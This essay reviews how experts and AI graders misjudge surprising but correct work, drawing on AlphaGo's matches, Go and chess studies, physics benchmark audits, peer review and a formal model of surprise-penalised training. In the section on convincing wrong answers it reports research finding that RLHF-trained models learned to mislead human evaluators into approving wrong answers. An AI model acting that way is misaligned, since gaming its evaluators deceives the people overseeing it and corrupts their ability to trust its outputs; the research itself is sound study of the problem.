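A commentator who calls a move strange may not have judged its value, as they would have by calling it a mistake. According to the reporting from Seoul, the commentators could not begin to evaluate move 37, and their uncertainty lasted well beyond it. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's estimate put the program ahead from about halfway through the game, while the professionals still couldn't tell who was winning. They had had the same trouble the day before. In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016), Tanguy Chouard describes Redmond calling the first game "very close" shortly before Lee resigned.

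This uncertainty affected the engineers too. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that the team lost some confidence late in game 2 because the commentators kept changing their minds. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was rising at the time.

In training with an algorithm such as COACH, an evaluator's "I can't tell" should count as zero feedback, which leaves the agent's policy unchanged. But if the rating form has no such option, or if the evaluator feels that a professional ought to have an opinion, the evaluator may give a low score instead.

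Experts can also find a move unusual and still judge it sound. When DeepMind published games that AlphaGo had played against itself, Fan asked two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, about an odd early exchange. *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* reports that they thought it was unusual but "does not lose anything". Gu may have been less generous during the Lee match. One user of the forum thread had seen comments that Gu and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move in game 2 and put it at the level of a lower-ranked professional. The user wasn't sure they meant the shoulder hit (move 37), so this is weak evidence about that move. It does fit the idea that experts are better at telling unusual moves from bad ones when they have time to analyse.

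AlphaGo won the game, but a win doesn't prove that any one move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) checked the moves more directly by analysing the game with KataGo, a later program that also plays far better than any human. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Move 37 therefore seems to have been both surprising and correct, although two programs that learned in similar ways could make the same mistake.

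### Move 78 and the errors that followed

Lee won only the fourth game, thanks to a surprising move of his own. At move 78 he placed a white stone in the middle of AlphaGo's territory. Google gave this move the same probability as move 37. Redmond calls it "really brilliant" in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The London Review of Books (2016) reported that people soon named it the Touch of God.

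By the next day Redmond had changed his mind. Garlock, who spent the rest day with him in Seoul, wrote in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) that Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the move "didn't actually work". AlphaGo should have been able to answer it, but made a fatal mistake at move 79.

Whether this makes move 78 an error depends on the task. The move failed if the task was to find one that holds up against the best reply, but if the task was to win that game against AlphaGo from a difficult position, a move that was hard to answer may have been the best one available. Outcome checks miss this difference because a single win gives credit to an unsound move when the opponent misses the best reply.

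Later in that game, AlphaGo itself made unexpected errors. The British Go Association describes several of its moves as strange and says that they lost points, and Hassabis said his team would have to find out why the program had made so many mistakes. An observer who penalised these moves for looking odd would have been right.

Mistakes that looked normal to experts are less famous because they surprised no one. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, AlphaGo's openings against Fan in 2015 looked reassuringly familiar, and some contained cautious extensions that are inefficient by the standards of modern programs. Experts had played such shapes for decades, so a panel of experts would probably have approved of them.

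### An apparent blunder that nobody settled

In game 5, an early move by AlphaGo looked like a mistake, but accounts of it differ. Redmond pointed to move 48. The British Go Association calls it a clear mistake and gives Redmond's estimate that it lost about five points. Lee was about 2.5 points behind when he resigned, so five points could have decided the game. According to Google's match log, the early move might have been "a creative and effective new move".

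In *Challenge Match*, Fan, who could study AlphaGo's data, places the apparent blunder at move 58. AlphaGo made an exchange there that let Lee capture a group of its stones, but AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, and Fan explains that the dead stones had helped AlphaGo gain elsewhere. He thought the exchange was foolish for a player looking for the best move, but did not think it had put AlphaGo behind.

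A steady estimate could mean that AlphaGo had already accounted for the compensation, or that it had missed the damage. The estimate can't show which, because it comes from the same program that chose the move. An estimate from an independent program would be better evidence.

Before game 2, observers who saw AlphaGo make an odd move in an early fight would probably have called it a blunder. By game 5 they had seen move 37, and Google's log shows that some were ready to believe an odd move was a discovery. An agent's reputation can therefore change how evaluators interpret the same degree of surprise.

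The standard example of surprise being mistaken for skill comes from chess. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) quotes Murray Campbell, one of the computer's designers, saying that a bug made it play a random move near the end of the first game. According to Silver, Kasparov's side looked for a reason and concluded that the computer had seen extremely far ahead. Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, but the effect on Kasparov is harder to establish, since he won that game and complained at the time about the second one, where Deep Blue played well. If the story is right, Kasparov made the same mistake as the model judges that rated scrambled sentences "more creative" than real ones.

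### What AlphaGo learned from

AlphaGo was not trained on any of these reactions. DeepMind first showed it thousands of expert games to teach it how people play, then had it play against different versions of itself and learn from the results. A poster in the forum thread, citing an interview with one of the developers, wrote that the team used the same version throughout the match.

The first stage, learning from human games, includes something like a penalty on surprise. Programs of this kind usually learn by reducing the surprise, −ln p(a), of each expert move under their own predictions. This pushes the program towards moves that experts would make, and by Google's figure it would have given move 37 almost no probability. AlphaGo could still choose the move because it also looked ahead and used a second network that predicted the winner. Self-play training rewarded any move that helped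 it win, however strange.

If DeepMind had instead asked a panel of professionals to approve or disapprove of each move within a few seconds, the panel would have rewarded the familiar extensions from the Fan games and given move 37 a poor score or none. The program would have become better at playing moves that professionals recognise as good. This is useful for a weak program, since most moves that shock a professional really are bad, but it becomes a problem when the program can find good moves that the panel can't.

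Asking the panel in the evening would have changed the scores. After game 2, Redmond said that AlphaGo had made "innovative and dangerous looking moves" and made them work. He also praised move 78 on the day it won the game, before he had found the flaw in it. By evening the panel would have known who had won, so part of its approval would only have repeated the result, which DeepMind's program could get without the panel.

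### Why famous moves mislead

Books and documentaries make surprising moves seem brilliant more often than they are, because people retell the ones that turn out well and rarely retell the ones that lost points. Suppose, using invented figures, that only 10 of 100 surprising moves are good, and that half of the good ones become famous but only 1% of the bad ones do. On average, 5 good moves and 0.9 bad ones would become famous, so about 85% of the famous moves would be good even though 90% of the surprising moves were bad.

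The same selection bias affects the quotations. People repeat "I thought it was a mistake" because the move was good. Commentators must have said much the same about thousands of real mistakes, but nobody has reason to remember those remarks. Even this match is weaker evidence that surprising moves are good when the other odd moves are included: one was good, one worked although it shouldn't have, several lost points, and one is still in dispute.

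### Seventy years of professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, avoided this problem by taking moves from every game in a large archive, famous or not. They analysed 5.86 million decisions by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. For each decision, KataGo picked its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality score is

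quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the human's 52%, the human's move scores 97.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the archive had played before. More than half of these moves came before move 10, and 99% of games had left known sequences by move 21. They then compared the novel moves with all the others, before and after programs overtook people in 2016 and 2017, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table gives average quality relative to other moves in the earlier period, as calculated from their estimates:

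| | Other moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman programs | +0.60 | +0.50 |

In the earlier period, the move that left known play lowered a player's winning chances by about 0.6 percentage points compared with other moves. A professional who distrusted unfamiliar moves was therefore right on average, but only by a small margin. In the later period the gap was about 0.09 points, a drop of some 85% within a few years, because players had started trying better new moves. An evaluator who learned before 2016 how far to distrust unfamiliar moves would now be too harsh, and couldn't tell this from their own reactions.

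These are averages over moves by human professionals, who don't experiment at random, so they provide little evidence about a program in training that constantly tries odd moves. The measure is also rough. It captures novelty rather than surprise, and it counts only one move per game as novel, so later moves are grouped with the other moves even though their positions were also new.

Using KataGo as the judge raises another difficulty, because professionals now study with similar programs and could score well by copying their moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing the roughly 40% of decisions that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016. They also added 600,000 moves by a program to the archive, dated just before the change, so that sequences memorised from such programs would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed. So players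 had learned something more general than particular moves, though they may also have come to prefer the kinds of moves that such programs rate highly.

The quality of professional Go play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo. The first ten moves are a possible exception, since they seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings and then dropped them because they couldn't appreciate their value. This is speculation about a small change in the data, but if it is right, experts rejected good unfamiliar moves even when no machine was involved.

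Small differences in winning chances are hard to detect from game results, which helps explain how professionals could go wrong for so long even though every game has a winner. If two moves differ by 0.61 percentage points in winning chances, it takes about 54,000 games with each move before the expected difference in results reaches twice its standard error. No human player gets that many. A program that plays against itself can, and it can also estimate winning chances move by move, so it can correct small errors of judgement that a person would never discover from game results alone.

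### Showing grandmasters what they had missed

Go players took up the new ideas on their own, over several years. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some chess ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They compared the lines of play it chose with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the two, which they called concepts. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples, which removed 97.6%, and then dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games already seemed to contain them.

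Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then worked through positions that illustrated the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's calculations | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
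|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If every concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles, the standard error can't be below about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error. This is still decent evidence of improvement, but there was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may just have taught the grandmasters to look for stranger moves.

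The first column matters most for feedback. Some of the best players in the world, with time to think, chose AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time. The researchers had picked positions where even two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so we can't infer from this how often the players would choose its move in ordinary positions. But in these positions, an evaluator who approved only of their own choice would have rejected most of AlphaZero's moves.

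One puzzle shows how a good move can look like a waste of time. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king, and in one line White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. This benefit appears four moves after the bishop's detour, so an evaluator who reacted to the detour alone would not have seen it.

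After seeing the calculations, the grandmasters mostly liked the ideas, describing them as "clever" and "very nice". One called a pawn advance "not natural" but accepted that it worked. So the experts could recognise that a surprising move was correct once they were shown the reasons for it. Neither this study nor the Go study asked experts to rate the moves before seeing those reasons, so we still don't know how often experts mark down a good move on sight.

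The earlier version of the chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. They had thought of the move, so it can't have been a complete surprise. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. If so, warning experts that an odd move may be coming will not always be enough to make them judge it fairly.

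## Grading work that the evaluator could not have produced

AlphaZero's moves gave the grandmasters' puzzles a trustworthy answer key, which new research lacks. Graders usually compare an agent's answer with a reference answer that an expert prepared. If the two differ, the agent or the expert has made a mistake, and a grader who could not have solved the problem may be unable to tell which.

### Agent, reference or grader

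Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to find out why graders had rejected answers by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One problem asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the program that compared them wrongly gave the model no credit.

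In a problem about the apparent angles between stars, the model's answer was 2 − √2 and the reference answer was −√2. The reference solution had the right formula but an error in the final arithmetic. Someone who knew no relativity could have caught this, because the question asked for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), which can't be negative since a cosine is never more than 1.

The model itself was wrong on a problem in quantum field theory that asked for the sum of three numbers. It correctly worked out that they were 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead.

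A grader who knows only that the answer and the reference differ can't tell the three cases apart. The star problem has a giveaway, but most research calculations don't, and a grader who can't redo the work can do little except trust the reference.

### Physicists who had to correct their own solutions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. Contributors often changed a calculation from one of their recent papers, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four, so that nobody could look up the answer. *TheoPhysEval* also turns formulas into numbers before grading, which avoids mismatches like the one in the rope problem.

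The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search, got 49 of the 50 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original human solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. Chandra and colleagues say only that there were "several" such cases. If there were five, Astra would first have scored 44 out of 50, and five of its six apparent errors would have been the experts' errors.

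This procedure finds a faulty reference only when the agent's answer differs from it. If an agent and an expert made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check the reference. That could have happened, since some contributors used AI tools to help solve their problems.

The first marking wrongly treated disagreement as error. This didn't require surprise, since a program that compared two numbers would have made the same mistake. Every disagreement is surprising in a weak sense to someone who trusts the reference. A physicist who is 90% sure of their own answer leaves 10% for all the others together, so any other answer has a surprise of at least −ln(0.1), or 2.30. But the agent's method may have been ordinary. Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which known techniques can solve, and an agent can beat an expert on one just by avoiding a slip.

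The one problem Astra failed shows that a question can also be at fault. It showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, with at most five terms and round coefficients. Whoever drew the curve knew the equation, but the solver had only the picture, and the intended solution also stretched the wording of the question a little. No agent solved it. The researchers also found that they had not fully specified the conventions for two other problems, so they accepted the agents' choices.

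### Disagreements with a better agent

How often a disagreement points to a faulty reference depends on how good the agent is. Suppose that 10% of reference answers are wrong, that agents and experts make their mistakes independently, and that they never arrive at the same wrong answer:

| In 1,000 problems | Agent right 50% of the time | Agent right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent is wrong | 450 | 18 |
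| Only the reference is wrong | 50 | 98 |
| Both are wrong | 50 | 2 |
| Share of disagreements in which the agent is right | 50/550 = 9% | 98/118 = 83% |

A developer who worked with the weaker agent would correctly learn that a mismatch almost always means the agent is wrong. With the better agent and the same references, that rule would usually be wrong. The 10% figure is invented, but it is not pessimistic. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective.

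In training, a wrong reference does the most harm when the agent sometimes reproduces it. Suppose an agent writes four answers to a problem, three of them right and the fourth matching a wrong reference. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. By the advantage formula used in the arithmetic experiment, the right answers each get −0.58 and the wrong one gets +1.73. If no answer matches the reference, the agent learns nothing from the problem. That is usually what happens when the reference contains an expert's unusual mistake, but a common mistake in the reference can teach the agent to make it too.

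### An audit of 250 rejected answers

The results from Ansari and colleagues fit the second column of the table. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the original graders rejected its answers to 250 of them. Physics doctoral students then reviewed every rejection. They attributed the rejection to a flawed question or reference answer in 143 cases, to a grader error in 95 and to a model error in only 12.

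Reviewers included a case among the 143 whenever the question or the reference was defective, regardless of the answer's quality, so the model was not necessarily right in all of them. One question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data, so it had no right answer.

The reviewers themselves often disagreed. Two of them looked at 196 of the cases, and they gave different verdicts on 56, or 29%, which a third reviewer then settled. Most of these disputes were about whether to blame the question or the grader. In 22 cases, or 11% of those with two reviews, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. These were trained people with the question, the reference and the answer in front of them. (They also had a preliminary review written by an AI model, which may have pushed some verdicts in the same direction.)

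In one of the audited cases, expectation may have contributed to a wrong reference answer. The question was whether a weight on a spring with friction could return to its resting position sooner if the friction was below a certain level. Physics students learn that this level, called critical damping, brings the weight to rest fastest without overshooting. The reference answer was no. The model answered yes, which is correct because a weight with less friction can reach the resting position sooner and then overshoot it. The person who wrote the reference answer seems to have applied the familiar rule to a question it doesn't quite fit, though they may have misread the question.

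### Graders who find errors that aren't there

Yeadon and colleagues tested how a wrong reference answer affects AI graders. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to physics problems from three AI models and identified which ones contained errors and where. They then took 50 solutions they had judged error-free and showed each one to seven AI graders, along with a reference answer presented as correct. The graders accepted most of the solutions when the reference answer was in fact correct. When it was a wrong answer from another model's attempt at the same problem, the share of solutions they marked as containing an error rose by 58 percentage points.

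In 165 of the 199 cases where the wrong reference turned a pass into a fail, the graders blamed a step in the middle of the working instead of simply reporting that the solution reached a different conclusion. A developer who read such a report might take it as separate evidence that the answer was wrong, even though the step was sound and the grader found fault with it only after seeing the false reference.

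This experiment resembles the test for whether feedback responds to surprise, because it changes what the evaluator expects but not the work. However, the false reference also serves as evidence, since a grader with good reason to believe that one answer is correct has good reason to believe that a different answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on a reference is not necessarily irrational, but the invented faults are harder to defend.

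Graders can also reject correct work even when no reference answer misleads them. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five AI models marked physics answers written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. On nine questions, all five gave zero to an answer that a human marker had given full marks. The study attributes such rejections to the graders failing to recognise correct physics in an unexpected form or phrasing. Showing them the right answer did not help in these cases. This result looks more like a penalty on surprise than any other evidence from graded physics, but the researchers inferred the cause from the answers and did not measure how improbable the graders found those answers.

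### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, researchers can sometimes grade a proof without relying on the grader's judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard (roughly, that no fast method is likely to do it). The release included a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

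Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. Neither the novelty of the construction nor a reader's opinion of it affects the result. If a developer gave an agent a reward of 1 for every proof that passed, a completely new construction would earn as much as one from a textbook. Scientific American reported that Lean certification of another OpenAI proof, on the equations of fluid flow, "all but guarantees its correctness".

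Moshkovitz's remark is about novelty rather than surprise. Someone who had always believed the conjecture could find the construction completely new and the conclusion exactly what they expected. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* gives better evidence of surprise. It concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and for decades mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement could do much better than a rescaled square grid. The AI proof constructs better arrangements for infinitely many values of n. Nobody had put a probability on the earlier expectation, but it was on record long before the proof, so a panel that scored answers by its own beliefs would probably have marked the correct answer wrong.

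A machine check covers only the statement in the code, so somebody still has to confirm that it is the one they care about. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* disputes whether the Lean code and the documents released with it support everything OpenAI announced. Experts can settle such a dispute without understanding the proof's strategy, by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

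### Grant proposals

Most research has no formal version to check, and a research proposal has no result to check either. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how experts judge proposals by working with a US medical school to assign reviewers at random in a real grant competition. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals on a 10-point scale, for a total of 2,130 scores. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities, and reviewers did not know who else was reviewing.

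The most novel proposals got lower scores, but among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score. The penalty for high novelty was about as large as the effect of the reviewer's field, which accounted for a difference of 1.1 points between the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject and those furthest from it. The standard deviation of scores was 1.7 points, after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers.

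The specialists closest to a proposal's topic gave the lowest scores, so choosing the most expert grader may not be a fair way to grade unfamiliar work. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. Some of these faults may be real and others only departures from the field's usual practice, but the scores don't show which are which.

Random assignment makes the result about specialists convincing, because the same proposals went to both near and distant reviewers. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so they used statistical controls instead, and nobody knew how good the proposals really were. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case some of the lower scores would be deserved.

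### Finished papers

Journal reviewers judge research after it has produced results, and novelty seems to help at that stage. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed about 27,300 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if it cited journals that other papers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6).

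Most of the preference came from editors. Reviewers were about neutral across all journals with review data, although those at the physics journals somewhat favoured the most novel papers. Editors sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Among papers with equally enthusiastic reviews, editors accepted the most novel ones 7.0 points more often, and at the biology journal *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points.

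Conventionality helped even more than novelty. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth. A manuscript can be both novel and conventional, because novelty was measured from its most unusual pairs of journals and conventionality from a typical pair. The most successful papers generally had a few unusual pairs among mostly familiar ones.

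The researchers needed a published version of each manuscript to measure its novelty, but they could not find one for about half of the papers that *Cell* had rejected. If novel papers were more likely to go missing after a rejection, the remaining data would make them look more successful than they were. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, however, found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers typically appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected, and that other scientists are slow to recognise them. Both studies could be right if people with novel work send it to less prominent journals in the first place.

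### Why the two kinds of review differ

Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation from Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which evaluators are unbiased and even like ideas that change their minds. An idea can only change an evaluator's mind if the evaluator doubts it at first. A finished paper contains results that can overcome that doubt, but a proposal doesn't.

Suppose a reviewer gives an unexpected claim a 10% chance of being true. A paper then reports a result that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, so the reviewer should now give the claim a 53% chance. Someone reviewing the proposal for the same study has no result to consider and stays at 10%. The proposal gets a poor score and the paper gets a fair one, though both reviewers reasoned correctly.

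Other differences between the studies could also matter. Novel ideas may be worse on average at the proposal stage, since many that fail never become papers. The two teams also looked at different ranges of novelty. Boudreau and colleagues found a penalty only at the extreme, and comparing whole fifths could hide a similar penalty on a few very strange papers.

If the model is right, the timing of feedback matters as much as the evaluator's attitude to novelty. An evaluator who rates each of an agent's moves as it happens is like a grant reviewer, while one who rates the moves after the game is closer to a journal reviewer.

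None of these studies measured surprise directly, because nobody asked the evaluators what they expected before showing them the work. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty and distance from the reviewer's field. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how rare a combination was in the literature as a whole, which may differ from how rare it seemed to a particular reviewer. Yeadon and colleagues deliberately changed the graders' expectations but did not measure them, and Chandra and colleagues compared answers without recording anyone's expectations. Ansari and colleagues came close on two of their benchmarks by asking physicists to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. Comparing these outlines with the models' solutions would show which correct solutions took an unexpected route.

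### Approval of convincing wrong answers

An evaluator who can't check an answer may also accept a wrong one because it looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on people's judgements. They concluded that their models had learned from an imperfect reward to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

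They also tried the opposite, rewarding a model only when its answers to reading questions were correct or its programs passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The reward did not improve the model's explanations of its answers to the reading questions, so these were often unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". That is a reasonable response to a correct answer with a poor explanation. But if a developer counts only approvals, "unsure" counts the same as a rejection, and the model can get more reward by learning to explain wrong answers well.

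Newer studies have found similar problems in AI graders. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* describes graders that accepted wrong answers because the answers looked plausible. Giving these graders the correct answer did help, because they could see that the numbers differed. A sound reference therefore helps graders catch convincing errors more than it helps them recognize correct answers in an unfamiliar form.

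A false reference can remove that protection. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the graders that each wrong answer was correct. The graders reported errors 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no reference. In 177 cases, a grader without a reference had found the exact step where a solution first went wrong. The graders passed the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given the false one.

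Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the strongest grader without a reference, but it was no better than the others at resisting the false references. It reported errors in 83% of these solutions without a reference and in 19% when the reference repeated the mistake.

Even checking an answer against a correct reference can't reveal bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. One model was asked whether adding a mute to a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It correctly answered "lowers", but argued from the loudness of the resonance instead of its frequency. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions with a right answer and an error somewhere in the working, though the argument for the answer itself failed in only two of them. The graders were no better at spotting these errors with the true answer than with no answer. An agent rewarded for matching the reference would get full marks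 for all 24.

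## Working out when correct but novel strategies lose

Suppose an evaluator can see exactly how good each action is, but still takes off marks for surprise. A little algebra shows how large the deduction must be before a better strategy scores below a familiar one. Let the evaluator's score be

f(a) = q(a) − kS(a)

where q(a) is the quality of action a, S(a) = −ln p(a) is its surprise under the evaluator's expectations, and k is the weight on surprise. With k = 0, the score is accurate. The observer model in the maze-game experiment was the opposite extreme, since its scores depended on surprise alone. A strategy that is new to the world but that the evaluator saw coming loses nothing under this formula, so "novel" here means unexpected by the evaluator.

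### The gain a surprising action needs

Call the better but surprising action n and the familiar one m. The surprising action gets the lower score when q(n) − kS(n) < q(m) − kS(m), which rearranges to

q(n) − q(m) < k[S(n) − S(m)]

So it loses when its gain in quality is smaller than k times its extra surprise.

In this board game example, quality is the chance of winning. The evaluator gives the familiar move a probability of 0.3 and the surprising one 0.0001, which was Google's estimate for move 37. The other figures are invented. The surprises are 1.2 and 9.2, a gap of 8.0, so if k is 0.02, the penalty on the surprising move is 0.16 larger. That move raises the chance of winning by only 0.05, so it scores 0.11 lower even though it is better.

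The surprising move would score higher if k were below 0.006, or if the evaluator had given it a probability above about 1 in 41. Small improvements are the most likely to lose. At k = 0.02, each tenfold drop in the probability the evaluator assigns lowers a move's score by about 0.046, so a move that raised the winning chance by 0.20 would still score higher even at 1 in 10,000.

### Training near a reference model

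Developers often train a language model to score well while staying close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The agent maximises its average score minus b times the average of ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)], where π(a) is the agent's probability for an action, π_ref(a) is the reference model's, and b is the price of moving away. At the best policy, f(a) − b ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] is the same for every action. If it weren't, the agent could do better by shifting probability towards the actions with higher values. Solving for π(a) gives

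π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(f(a)/b)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out a short proof.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of n against m by exp{[f(n) − f(m)]/b}. In the example, with b = 0.1, accurate scores would multiply the odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. With the penalty, the factor is exp(−1.1), so the odds fall to about a third of their reference value.

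The surprising move stays rare whether the scores are accurate or biased. If the reference model shares the evaluator's expectations, the odds start at 1 to 3,000. Accurate scores would improve them only to about 1 to 1,800, and biased scores would worsen them to about 1 to 9,000. The pull towards the reference model also penalizes surprise, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that it distorts the trained model's preferences even when the reward is accurate. This penalty adds to the evaluator's, so the surprising move becomes as likely as the familiar one only when its gain reaches (k + b) times its extra surprise.

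However, a developer can lower b and usually doesn't know k. At b = 0.01, accurate scores would multiply the surprising move's odds by 148, while the biased scores would divide them by about 60,000. With biased scores, a developer who lowered b in the hope of finding new strategies would make this one less likely.

### How the penalty narrows the range of outputs

If the evaluator's expectations match the reference model, p(a) = π_ref(a), and the penalty −kS(a) equals k ln π_ref(a). Putting this into the formula for the trained policy gives

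π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(1 + k/b) · exp(q(a)/b)

Zhang and colleagues derive the same exponent in *Verbalized Sampling*, using their typicality bias in place of k. An exponent above 1 makes likely outputs likelier and unlikely ones rarer. The effect is easiest to see with four equally good outputs and k = 0.02:

| Reference model | Trained with b = 0.1 (exponent 1.2) | Trained with b = 0.01 (exponent 3) |
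|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 80% |
| 30% | 29% | 17% |
| 15% | 13% | 2% |
| 5% | 3% | 0.1% |

With k = 0, training would leave the first column unchanged, because outputs with equal scores keep their relative odds from the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) treats even this as a problem, since no value of b can then make a rare good output more likely relative to a common one.

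To calculate the exponent, the bias must be expressed per nat of total surprise. For a 200-token answer, the measured typicality bias converts to about 0.003, which gives an exponent of 1.03 at b = 0.1 but almost 4 at b = 0.001. A weak bias can therefore narrow outputs a lot if the pull towards the reference model is also weak.

When the evaluator's expectations differ from the reference model, the trained policy is proportional to π_ref(a) · p(a)^(k/b) · exp(q(a)/b). The bias then pulls the agent towards what the evaluator expects. This could even make the agent's behavior more varied, if the evaluator expects actions the reference model rarely takes.

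Narrowing is not always harmful. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), whether the trained policy ends up more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the target responses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested narrowing alone by sampling from base models with the probabilities of whole answers raised to the power 4, the exponent that k = 3b would produce. On MATH-500, a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points in three models. In the one model where they compared coverage, narrowing made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but eight attempts per problem solved only 400 of the 500 problems, against 408 with ordinary sampling.

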